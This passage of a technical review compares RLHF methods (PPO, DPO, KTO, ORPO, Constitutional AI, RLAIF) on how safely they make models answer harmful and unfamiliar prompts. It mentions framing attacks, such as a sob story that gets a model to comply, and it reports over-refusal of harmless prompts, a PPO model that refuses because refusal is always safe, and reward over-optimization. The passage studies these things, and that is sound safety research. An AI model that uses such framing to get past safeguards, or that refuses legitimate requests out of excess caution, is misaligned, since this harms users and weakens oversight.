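The theorem states that if PPO fits a reward model to the preference data and then maximizes its objective exactly, any model it can produce also minimizes the DPO loss on the same data, but PPO can't produce every model that minimizes the DPO loss.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. The DPO loss of PPO's exact solution equals the reward model's loss, which was already at its minimum. So if PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, the model that exploits it is also a solution for DPO.

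For the second half, Xu and colleagues built an example with three possible responses and one training pair, in which response 1 is preferred to response 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimizer of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write a and b for the trained model's probabilities of responses 1 and 2. The reference model gives both the same probability, so its terms cancel and the loss is

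$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive, however small a is. Response 3 doesn't appear in the loss, so a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 can have the same loss as one that always gives response 1. PPO's objective rules this out because the KL penalty is infinite for any response that the reference model never gives. If response 1 is a refusal and response 2 is compliance, response 3 might be nonsense, or another way of complying that nobody labelled.

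In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that the example relies on two unrealistic assumptions. The first is that DPO's implicit reward can be wrong by any amount. The second is that people prefer response 1 every time, which requires an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. They drop both assumptions and prove that DPO can still fail when the reference model gives too little probability to some responses, while PPO-style training need not fail in that case.

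The example also depends on the zero in the reference model's row, whereas a real language model gives every response some probability. Suppose it gives response 3 a probability of one in a million, and the reward model, which wasn't trained on that response, overrates it. With β at 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used, a reward 1 unit above that of response 1 would give response 3 about 4% of the probability in PPO's solution. A reward 2 units above would give it more than 99%. So the KL penalty protects PPO only against small reward errors.

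A more basic limit is that the theorem concerns minimizers, not the path training takes. Training starts at the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps, so it may never go near the odd solution in the table. It wouldn't in the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable score, because the DPO loss then depends only on the difference between the first two scores. Training raises the first, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged, which moves the model towards PPO's solution.

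In a neural network, however, responses share parameters, so training on two of them can change the probability of a third. Xu and colleagues looked for this in a synthetic task with eight prompts, eight responses and preferences that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses improbable. The problem can therefore arise in training as well as in theory, but the task is too small to show how often it arises in language models. The three-response example has no prompt, so it can't be used to predict what happens when someone rewords a request.

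### Safety training on Llama 2

The main safety experiment used SafeRLHF, a data set with more than 30,000 entries. Each entry has a question and two responses, with labels for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. Xu and colleagues merged these labels into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

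They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and then applied PPO or DPO. They scored the results with two models released by the creators of SafeRLHF, one for helpfulness and one for harm, neither of which was used in training. The safety rate below is the share of responses that the harm model classified as safe. Helpfulness is relative to Beaver, the SafeRLHF creators' own model, and higher is better.

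| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
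| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Plain DPO made the model only slightly safer and noticeably less helpful. Xu and colleagues suspected this was because the model, which had been trained on Alpaca, wrote responses unlike those in SafeRLHF. They therefore fine-tuned it further on SafeRLHF's safe responses and ran DPO again from there, which raised safety by 16.4 points. Some of that gain may have come from the fine-tuning rather than from DPO.

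Next they removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, which improved both safety and helpfulness. One response in each of these pairs was still marked as preferred, so DPO had been learning to favour one harmful response over another. Removing the pairs with two safe responses raised safety again, to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell by more than 5 points because those pairs had taught the model to be helpful.

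### Was it the data or the algorithm?

Plain DPO scored 55.4%, 44.1 points below PPO's 99.5%. The extra fine-tuning and the two rounds of filtering recovered 40.4 of those points without changing the DPO loss. Someone who saw only the first two results would blame the loss for a gap that changes to the data almost closed.

But PPO needed none of these repairs. It was 99.5% safe when trained from the Alpaca model and 99.6% safe when trained from the model fine-tuned on safe responses, so the choice of starting model, which mattered so much for DPO, barely affected PPO's safety. No version of DPO that was at least 95% safe came close to PPO's helpfulness. Whatever the cause, PPO has an advantage for developers with messy preference data and enough computing power.

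PPO also needed tuning. Xu and colleagues recommend using large batches, slowly updating the reference model toward the model being trained, and rescaling the estimates of how much better each response was than expected. On a general dialogue data set, these changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and DPO scored 0.611, so PPO was ahead even without them. The changes mattered far more in programming, where untuned PPO cut a model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, while tuned PPO raised it to 44.4%.

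The appendix of the paper complicates the case for PPO, because it also reports PPO's results on the filtered data.

| Preference pairs used | PPO: safety, helpfulness | DPO: safety, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5%, +1.69 | 71.8%, −1.62 |
| Without unsafe–unsafe pairs | 92.6%, +5.88 | 80.8%, +2.46 |
| Also without safe–safe pairs | 94.9%, −8.04 | 95.8%, −2.86 |

The first filter made DPO 9 points safer and PPO 7 points less safe. A plausible explanation is that PPO benefits from pairs of unsafe responses because its reward model learns degrees of harm from them, while DPO learns to write the milder unsafe response. After both filters, DPO was about as safe as PPO and much more helpful. The PPO model often refused to answer, because its reward model had been trained only on safety and a refusal is always safe.

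So which method looks better depends on the data set, and training both on the same data can put either one at a disadvantage. The paper's main comparison on Llama 2 avoids this by comparing DPO trained on the filtered pairs (95.8%) with PPO trained on all of them (99.5%). This is a reasonable way to compare two training recipes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the data also differ.

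The amount of training also differed. PPO ran for five epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.00001, and DPO ran for two epochs at a tenth of that rate. Learning rates aren't directly comparable across losses, but the plain DPO model may have moved less from its starting point. Comparing the two models at an equal KL divergence from the reference model would have tested this.

Each figure is also a single score with no range across repeated runs, which is a particular concern for PPO. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) measured how consistently each method changes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B across three random seeds. The changes representing helpfulness had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 under DPO and 0.257 under PPO, where 1 means the same direction. One PPO run is therefore weak evidence, though PPO's safety may vary less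 than its weights, since models with different weights can still behave alike.

### Iterative DPO as a remedy for response shift

Iterative DPO addresses response shift directly by replacing the fixed data set with the model's own responses. Xu and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on safe responses to generate new responses to the prompts. They then used a learned reward model to select the better ones and trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. The trained model became both the source of responses and the reference model for the next round.

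The first round of iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 86.7%, about 15 points higher than DPO on the original pairs from the same starting model. The second round reached 99.7%, level with PPO. On Llama 1, iterative DPO finished at 100.0% and PPO at 98.6%. Training with the DPO loss can evidently produce a very high safety rate on this test.

Iterative DPO closes the safety gap with PPO by using two parts of PPO, the reward model and fresh samples. This supports the view that PPO's safety advantage came from those parts and not from its loss. It doesn't show which part mattered, because the original responses and their labels were replaced together. Helpfulness stayed near −3, well below PPO's +1.69. This might be due to the loss or to the moving reference model, which lets each round drift further from the starting model, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

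The remedy failed in programming. On a set of hard competition problems, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and only 3.2% after iterative DPO, even though automatic tests labeled the programs almost perfectly. One likely reason is that the model often wrote no correct program to learn from. In those cases Xu and colleagues inserted a solution from the data set, which brought back off-policy data. Refusals are much easier to get than correct programs, because a model that was already safe 41.6% of the time produces many of them.

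If a framing, such as a story about a dying relative, gets the model to comply half the time, the model's own samples will include refusals that training can reward. If the framing works every time, the samples will contain no refusals, and sampling more responses will not help DPO or PPO.

Xu and colleagues measured safety on ordinary harmful questions, without jailbreaks, so their results don't show how models trained with PPO or DPO would respond to framing attacks. On Llama 2, fewer than 1% of responses were unsafe after PPO or after the later rounds of iterative DPO, so the two methods could hardly differ on these plain requests.

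### Later replications and rebuttals

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim that PPO is better. Raheja and Pochhi's survey presents Xu's result alongside that of Ivison and colleagues, who found that better preference data helped more than switching from DPO to PPO.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain theoretically when each method performs better. PPO-style training is at least as good as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model is too limited to represent the ideal policy. Sampling fresh responses for DPO does not necessarily close the gap. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO is at least as good. They tested this on GPT-2 Large, a much older and smaller model, with SafeRLHF prompts and three runs per condition. PPO-style training did better when they froze half of the language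 model's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model.

Xu's SafeRLHF experiments used a learned reward, although Shi and colleagues cite them as a case where PPO-style training wins "with a perfect reward signal". That description fits the programming tasks, where tests checked the answers. Another finding by Shi and colleagues may explain the safety results better. When they cut the training data to between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, a reward model learned the preferences more accurately than DPO did, especially with the fewest pairs. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas DPO has to learn how each successive token affects the final score.

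Plain DPO's weak result on SafeRLHF data recurred with one newer model but not with another. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) used DPO to train Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a version of the data, then tested them on a different set of harmful requests. The safety rate was 45.2% for Mistral and 78.3% for Llama. A modified form of training called POET raised these rates to 82.1% and 87.3%. The paper attributes the large gain on Mistral to safe and unsafe responses usually diverging in their opening words.

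Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison of PPO and DPO in *SafeDPO*. They trained several DPO variants and a PPO method from the same SFT model on SafeRLHF data. The PPO method, also called SafeRLHF, uses separate models to score helpfulness and harm. The SafeDPO method starts from helpfulness labels, reverses the preference in any pair where an unsafe response beat a safe one, and discards pairs of two unsafe responses. It can also require a wider gap between safe and unsafe responses.

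Without that extra margin, SafeDPO is ordinary DPO on almost exactly the data that gave Xu and colleagues 80.8%. Kim and colleagues report about 97% for SafeDPO, and the rate stayed high at every margin they tried, including zero. The loss and the rule for choosing pairs were practically the same, so the difference must come from something else, such as the starting model, the training settings or the model that judged the responses. In a human evaluation on 100 questions, SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and the PPO method scored 0.932.

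In the same evaluation, people rated the SFT model far more helpful than either safety-trained model (0.868 against about 0.50), which contradicted the automatic helpfulness scores. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their annotators using different criteria for helpfulness than the SafeRLHF data set does. Xu's experiment measured PPO's lead in helpfulness with a similar automatic score and used GPT-4 and human comparisons only on the separate dialogue data.

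Kim and colleagues also tested for over-refusal with XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look unsafe, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Training | Safe responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels, only pairs with a safe winner | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
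| PPO method (SafeRLHF) | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Changing the labels moved DPO's safety by 67 points. DPO trained on harmlessness labels and the PPO method differed by 3 points, or six prompts, which could easily be chance. SafeDPO responded safely to every unsafe prompt, but it also refused harmless prompts about four times as often as the PPO method, so at least part of its lead may come from being more cautious in general.

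## Six methods tested on unfamiliar harmful requests

The comparisons of PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF data mostly tested models on questions like those in training, but a framing attack uses an unfamiliar prompt. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on both familiar and unfamiliar harmful requests.

They started with LLaMA-7B, the Llama 1 model that Xu and colleagues also used, and fine-tuned it on general instructions without any safety data. This SFT model served as the baseline. From it they trained four others, using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, on the same mixture of 9,686 instruction examples and 10,796 safety examples. The sixth method, best-of-16 sampling, involves no further training of the language model. The SFT model generates 16 responses to a prompt, and the reward model built for PPO selects the highest-scoring one.

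The safety examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set that Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built as a sibling of SafeRLHF. Janiak and colleagues kept only pairs in which one response was safe and the other unsafe. For testing they used 2,465 other prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and two collections that played no part in training:

- BeaverTails, with 700 questions covering 14 kinds of harm. It is only moderately unfamiliar, because the same research group made both data sets. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, drew its training questions largely from people's attempts to provoke a chatbot.
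- DataAdvisor, with 1,000 prompts written by a language model. As *Data Advisor* (2024) explains, a model keeps a running summary of the harms the collection covers, identifies a gap such as cyberbullying, and writes the next prompt to fill it.

### False acceptance and false rejection

The false acceptance rate is the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. It is an attack success rate for requests that use no special attack. The false rejection rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, which measures over-refusal.

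Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses by comparing each one with a safe reference answer. It agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of false acceptance verdicts. However, the annotators rated responses from four models that weren't tested in the experiment, including the judge itself. If those four rarely gave harmful answers, even a poor judge could have scored well. A second check is more reassuring. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the judge on about 98.5% of safety verdicts for both the SFT model and the DPO model, even though those two models behaved very differently.

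The table shows false acceptance at temperature 0.1, a setting at which a model nearly always chooses its most probable words.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

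On familiar prompts, the four preference methods scored within 6 points of one another, and KTO looked slightly safer than PPO. On the unfamiliar DataAdvisor prompts, they were up to 50 points apart, and the model trained with KTO gave harmful answers to 371 prompts, compared with four for the model trained with PPO. Testing only on familiar prompts would not have revealed this difference.

At the same temperature, false rejection was at most 2.2% on three sets of ordinary instructions, so none of the methods achieved its low rate by refusing everything. But those instructions rarely look dangerous, so unlike XSTest, they can't show whether a model also refuses harmless questions that sound harmful.

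### Evidence that the loss matters

The comparison among DPO, KTO and ORPO is the strongest evidence so far that the loss itself can affect how a model responds to unfamiliar harmful requests. All three methods learn from a fixed data set, and here they shared a starting model and training data, yet their false acceptance rates on DataAdvisor were 2.6%, 37.1% and 50.1%, respectively. In mathematics, by contrast, Li estimated that the choice of loss made a difference of only about 1 point.

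Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole pattern. The SFT model had no safety training, so neither set of harmful requests was more familiar to it, but its false acceptance rate still rose from 17.4% to 91.4%. The DataAdvisor prompts must therefore be harder for this model to handle safely. One reason is that Janiak and colleagues limited the familiar test prompts to those with two safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF. Those responses came from Llama models fine-tuned on similar instructions, so such models had already answered every familiar test prompt safely at least twice.

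It is fairer to compare each method with SFT on the same test set. The next table, calculated from the rates above, shows the factor by which each method multiplied the SFT model's odds of a harmless response. Odds are a natural scale because, in the exact solution to the objective that PPO and DPO share, a reward gap multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
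|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 2.6 | 2.2 | 11 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 3.0 | 18 |
| DPO | 11 | 9.5 | about 400 |
| PPO | 3.2 | 6.3 | about 2,600 |

On this scale, safety training carried over to the new prompts under all four methods. KTO raised the odds more on DataAdvisor than on the familiar prompts, but even on the familiar prompts its effect was less than half of DPO's. That suggests KTO's training was weaker in general, and that this only became obvious on prompts where the SFT model nearly always complied.

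This explanation fits PPO less well. PPO had a smaller effect than KTO on the familiar prompts but a far larger one on DataAdvisor. The 2,600 figure is imprecise because it depends on only four harmful answers, but even at temperature 1.0, where PPO gave 20 harmful answers, the odds rose about 500-fold. PPO seems to have generalized better than KTO, but it also uses fresh samples and a reward model, so the loss alone may not explain the difference.

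### Why PPO and DPO came out close

PPO and DPO have the same target in theory, and the data here suited DPO because Janiak and colleagues left out pairs of two unsafe responses, which had hurt DPO in experiments by Xu and colleagues. They also left out pairs of two safe responses, but the model could still learn to be helpful from the instruction examples.

DPO also trained for five passes through the data, instead of the two in Xu's experiments, at the same learning rate and β. Its stronger result fits the view that the data and training schedule caused much of its poor safety in the earlier experiment.

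Which of the two methods was safer also depended on the test. DPO was safer on PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, while PPO was safer on DataAdvisor, where their rates at temperature 1.0 were almost equal (2.4% for DPO and 2.0% for PPO).

The methods differed more in how they refused. Janiak and colleagues measured "proactivity", meaning whether a response to a harmful request explains the dangers or offers a safe alternative. On DataAdvisor at temperature 0.1, DPO scored 55.7% and PPO 22.1%. DPO's responses also tended to be long, though a grieving user might prefer them to a bare refusal.

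The best-of-16 results show that the reward model alone does not explain PPO's success. At temperature 0.1, the 16 responses were probably near-copies, which left little to choose from. At temperature 1.0, the false acceptance rate on DataAdvisor fell from SFT's 91.3% to 73.9%. If each sample had an independent 8.7% chance of being harmless, matching the SFT model's rate, about 77% of prompts would have had at least one harmless response, and a perfect reward model could have cut the false acceptance rate to about 23%. Either the SFT model complied every time on many prompts, or the reward model often preferred a harmful response when a harmless one was available. PPO trained against the same reward model and almost eliminated harmful answers. The PPO model may have learned to refuse on training prompts where safe responses were common, then generalized to prompts where the SFT model almost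 never refused.

### A second model reverses DPO and KTO

Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2, a newer model from Alibaba, but left out PPO. The table compares false acceptance on the two models at temperature 1.0.

| Method | LLaMA, BeaverTails | LLaMA, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.1% | 91.3% | 60.3% | 83.4% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |
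| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 42.4% | 42.1% |

The paper lists 0.4% for Qwen2's SFT model on BeaverTails, next to an implausible false rejection rate of 60.3%. The two numbers were almost certainly swapped, since a BeaverTails figure of 60.3% would fit the gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts that the paper reports elsewhere.

On DataAdvisor, DPO beat KTO by 32 points on LLaMA but lost to it by 26 on Qwen2. For safety, the paper is wrong to describe its trade-offs as consistent across the two models. The choice of loss function, together with its settings, made a large difference on both models, but the ranking reversed, so a developer can't infer from the LLaMA result that DPO will be safer than KTO on another model.

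ORPO did worst of the preference methods on both. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in its loss is responsible. That term trains the model to imitate preferred responses, including the safe ones, so it should have helped make up for the lack of safety data in the first stage, but it evidently didn't help enough.

Newer models that already have safety training show much smaller differences. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct on safety prompts in four languages, then tested them on harder prompts in ten. The table gives average attack success rates.

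| Method | Qwen3, MultiJail | Qwen3, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 3, MultiJail | Llama 3, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.7% | 22.1% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| SFT | 17.1% | 19.0% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DPO | 19.5% | 18.9% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| KTO | 18.7% | 18.0% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| ORPO | 19.1% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 10.3% |

The four methods were never more than about 5 points apart, and KTO had a lower attack success rate than DPO in every column. The Qwen3 averages partly hide the methods' effects, because Qin and colleagues counted unusable answers as successful attacks and the model scored about 95% in Swahili under all four methods. Still, DPO's large advantage over KTO on the 2023 LLaMA model looks like the exception.

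### Unequal settings and single training runs

The hyperparameters may account for some of KTO's weakness. KTO and DPO used the same learning rate, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a higher one. KTO also used a β of 0.5, while DPO used 0.1. In both losses, β multiplies the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model, so with a larger β the trained model can reach the same loss while moving less from the reference model. The reference model here answered 91% of DataAdvisor's harmful prompts.

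The exact solution for PPO and DPO shows roughly how much β can matter. If a reference model refuses 8.6% of the time and refusal earns 1 more unit of reward than compliance, the trained model would refuse 41% of the time at a β of 0.5, and almost always at 0.1. KTO has a different loss, so these figures are only an analogy for it. The paper's single table of hyperparameters also doesn't explain why KTO did so much better than DPO on Qwen2.

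Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence from the SFT model below 6, because false refusals on the evaluation set rose steeply above that level. They describe no similar limit for the other methods. The adjustment makes it less likely that PPO's safety came from refusing indiscriminately, but it may also have fitted PPO to the evaluation data. PPO still refused 5.2% of the harmless prompts in one instruction set at temperature 1.0, more than twice DPO's 2.2%.

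The paper reports no repeated training runs with different random seeds. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts 1,000 times, so they reflect variation from the choice of prompts but not from retraining the models.

Other experiments give a rough idea of that variation. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds on Qwen3-8B and found differences of up to 2.3 points in harmful answers and 8 points in over-refusal. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most extreme case was a small Llama model whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Neither study used the same methods as Janiak and colleagues, but a 35-point gap between DPO and KTO is far larger than these differences. The 2- to 5-point gaps between PPO and DPO at temperature 0.1 could easily come from the seed.

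Changing the seed used in pretraining might matter even more. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training, including DPO, using two seeds for each. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, the particular pretraining run 32%, and the safety-training seed 19%. Janiak and colleagues made their comparison fair by using the same base model for every method, but a different pretraining run might have favoured another method.

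### How close the test comes to framing

DataAdvisor and BeaverTails are new collections of harmful requests, not persuasive rewordings of old ones. No request appeared both with and without a story, so the experiment can't measure the effect of framing. It gives evidence about prompt shift in general, but emotional framing is one kind of shift and may behave differently.

The training data, however, already contained some mild framing. To make the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF longer and more varied, Ji, Hong and colleagues used a language model to generate possible reasons for asking a harmful question and add them in the user's voice. One question about bribery, for example, begins with a company facing a government lawsuit. Models trained with any of the four preference methods could therefore have learned to refuse requests that come with a motive. These backgrounds mostly explain what the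 user wants and rarely include appeals for sympathy, so a plea from someone in mourning would probably still have been unfamiliar to all the models.

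## Human labels, AI labels and an AI teacher's answers

Janiak and colleagues gave every method the same labels, so their experiment can't show whether the source of the labels matters. Zeng and colleagues suspected that it does, because Anthropic had used AI feedback to train the Claude models that resisted their persuasion. Only experiments that control how the models are trained can test this.

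### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced Anthropic's form of AI feedback. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label any response as harmful, so they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

In the first stage, Bai and colleagues gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, which it usually produced. They then told the model to criticize each response using one of the principles, picked at random, and to rewrite the response to address the criticism. They repeated the criticism and rewriting up to four times per prompt, on about 183,000 prompts, most of which a model had written. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised responses, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

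In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first response gives shoplifting advice. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks for anyone who can't afford groceries. The criticisms were often inaccurate. For instance, the fourth one in this example was about upsetting young children, although nobody had mentioned children. Even so, the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

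In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate "feedback model" receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, a randomly chosen principle, and the two responses as options A and B. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become the label, so a label can record a 70% preference for one response rather than only which response was preferred. Bai and colleagues mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture, and trained the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Apart from the source of the harmlessness labels, this stage works like ordinary RLHF.

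### Harmless without being evasive

Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, often met sensitive questions with a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues found that the new model was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. Crowdworkers who compared the 52-billion-parameter models also rated it more harmless than the models trained on human feedback.

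This doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the two models differed in at least two other ways. The human labels came from a period when Anthropic asked workers only to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasion. For the new comparison, workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the older model was graded on a standard it hadn't been trained to meet. The older model also started reinforcement learning from a plain pretrained model, while the new one started from the model fine-tuned on revisions.

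On a separate measure, which scored each model's responses to 64 attack prompts without comparing models, both the human-feedback model and the constitutional model became less harmful as training went on.

With too much training, the model began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most hostile prompts. This is over-optimization of a learned reward, and it suggests that a model can learn to sound comforting without learning to help with anything harmful. Bai and colleagues left robustness to attacks for future work and did not compare plain requests with framed ones.

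### The same responses with different labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came closer to changing only the labels. They used Anthropic's public preference data, in which each conversation has two possible responses and a human label. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest of the three sizes they used, against each reward model, using a version of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO.

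Human evaluators then rated each response to a set of test conversations as harmless or harmful.

| Training | Harmless responses |
|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, human labels | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, AI labels | 88% |

Models trained on AI labels gave harmful responses 12% of the time, compared with 24% for models trained on human labels, and the difference was statistically significant. Evaluators liked the two kinds of model about equally on helpfulness and summarization.

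The AI labels agreed with the human ones on only about 72% of the harmlessness pairs, so PaLM 2 Large was not just copying people's judgements. It may have judged harm better than the human labellers did, but the labels also differed in form. Human labels recorded only which response won, while AI labels were probabilities. Bai and colleagues had found that probabilities worked much better than plain winners when the feedback model answered without reasoning first. Converting the AI labels to plain winners would have shown how much of the 12-point gain came from the difference in form.

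The size of the labeler may also matter. PaLM 2 Large was far bigger than the model it was training. Lee and colleagues also tried a labeler the same size as the trained model. This still helped with summarization and helpful dialogue, but they did not test it on harmlessness. On summarization, agreement with human labels fell from 78% for the largest labeler to 63% for the smallest. A developer with only a small labeler can't assume that the harmlessness result would hold.

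The evidence on framing attacks is indirect. The harmlessness data came from workers trying to bait a chatbot, so some conversations probably contained manipulative stories. But the test conversations came from the same collection as the training ones, and none appeared both with and without its story. A bare refusal also counted as harmless, and the experiment didn't test the harmlessness models for over-refusal.

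### Better judge or better teacher?

AI feedback often comes from a much stronger model than the one that wrote the answers used for SFT. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that this mismatch explained most of the reported gains.

Many open models at the time learned first from ShareGPT, a set of prompts with answers by GPT-3.5, and then from preferences labeled by GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues compared three recipes on the same prompts. The first used SFT on the GPT-3.5 answers alone. The second used a tenth of the prompts for the same kind of SFT and the rest for DPO on preferences labeled by GPT-4. The third used SFT on answers written by GPT-4, with no preference training.

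AI feedback often raised the score by more than 10 percentage points over the first recipe, but the third recipe matched or beat AI feedback for every base model tested. It did so even though GPT-4 was both the labeler and the final judge, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences. When GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers and also labeled the preferences, the second step added little.

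The scores measured how well models followed instructions, not safety. The criticism also doesn't explain the gap between 76% and 88% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because both models started from the same supervised model and neither imitated PaLM 2 Large's answers. But it does point to a missing comparison with SFT on PaLM 2 Large's own refusals. If that had also reached 88%, there would be no reason to credit the labels.

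In *Constitutional AI*, the model fine-tuned on revised responses was more harmful than the one trained with reinforcement learning on AI labels, so imitation was not enough in that case. However, the revisions came from a model that readily gave harmful answers until told to correct them, not from a stronger teacher.

### Cybercrime preferences tested on violence

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared a teacher's answers with ordinary preference data under six methods: SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. They trained two base models without prior safety training, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and OLMo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI.

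For the safety experiment, the researchers split PKU-SafeRLHF by type of harm. They took preference labels from about 12,300 pairs on cybercrime. They then tested whether the models would also respond safely to prompts about violence and physical harm, for which they assumed no preference labels were available.

The alternative was to have a teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write three answers to each violence prompt. Karouzos and colleagues marked each answer as preferred and the original response in the data set as rejected. They ran both SFT and preference training on this data. They call this pseudo-labeling, because no person or model compared the two responses.

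The table shows the percentage of responses to violence prompts that an automatic filter from OpenAI did not flag as unsafe, so higher is safer. In the "original data" columns, SFT used the data set's own responses on both types of harm, and the preferences covered only cybercrime. Without any training, Llama scored 32.9% and OLMo 48.2%.

| Method | Llama, original data | Llama, teacher's answers | OLMo, original data | OLMo, teacher's answers |
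|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 40.2% | over 95% | about 40% | 95.6% |
| DPO | about 43% | over 95% | 65.7% | 63.1% |
| KTO | 64.1% | 95.5% | 65.0% | 95.8% |
| ORPO | 46.6% | over 95% | 39.6% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 40.4% | 95.6% | 42.5% | 96.0% |

With the teacher's answers, nearly every method scored about 96%, including SFT without any preference training. With the original data, scores ranged from 40% to 66%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this and similar experiments on summarization and advice that how a developer adapts a model to new prompts often matters more than the preference objective. The safety results support this conclusion. Changing the data raised GRPO's score on Llama by 55 points, while the best and worst methods for Llama on the original data were 24 points apart.

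A gap of 24 points is still large, though, and the starting model could make an even bigger difference. With the same loss and preferences, KTO scored 70.5% on Llama when it started from the base model and 35.5% when it started from a model fine-tuned on cybercrime responses. On OLMo, KTO beat DPO by 18 points (76.5% to 58.1%) when both started from the base model, but the two were level after SFT on both types of harm. This is more evidence against a fixed ranking of KTO and DPO, whose order also differed between the two models that Janiak and colleagues tested.

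### Why the teacher's answers helped

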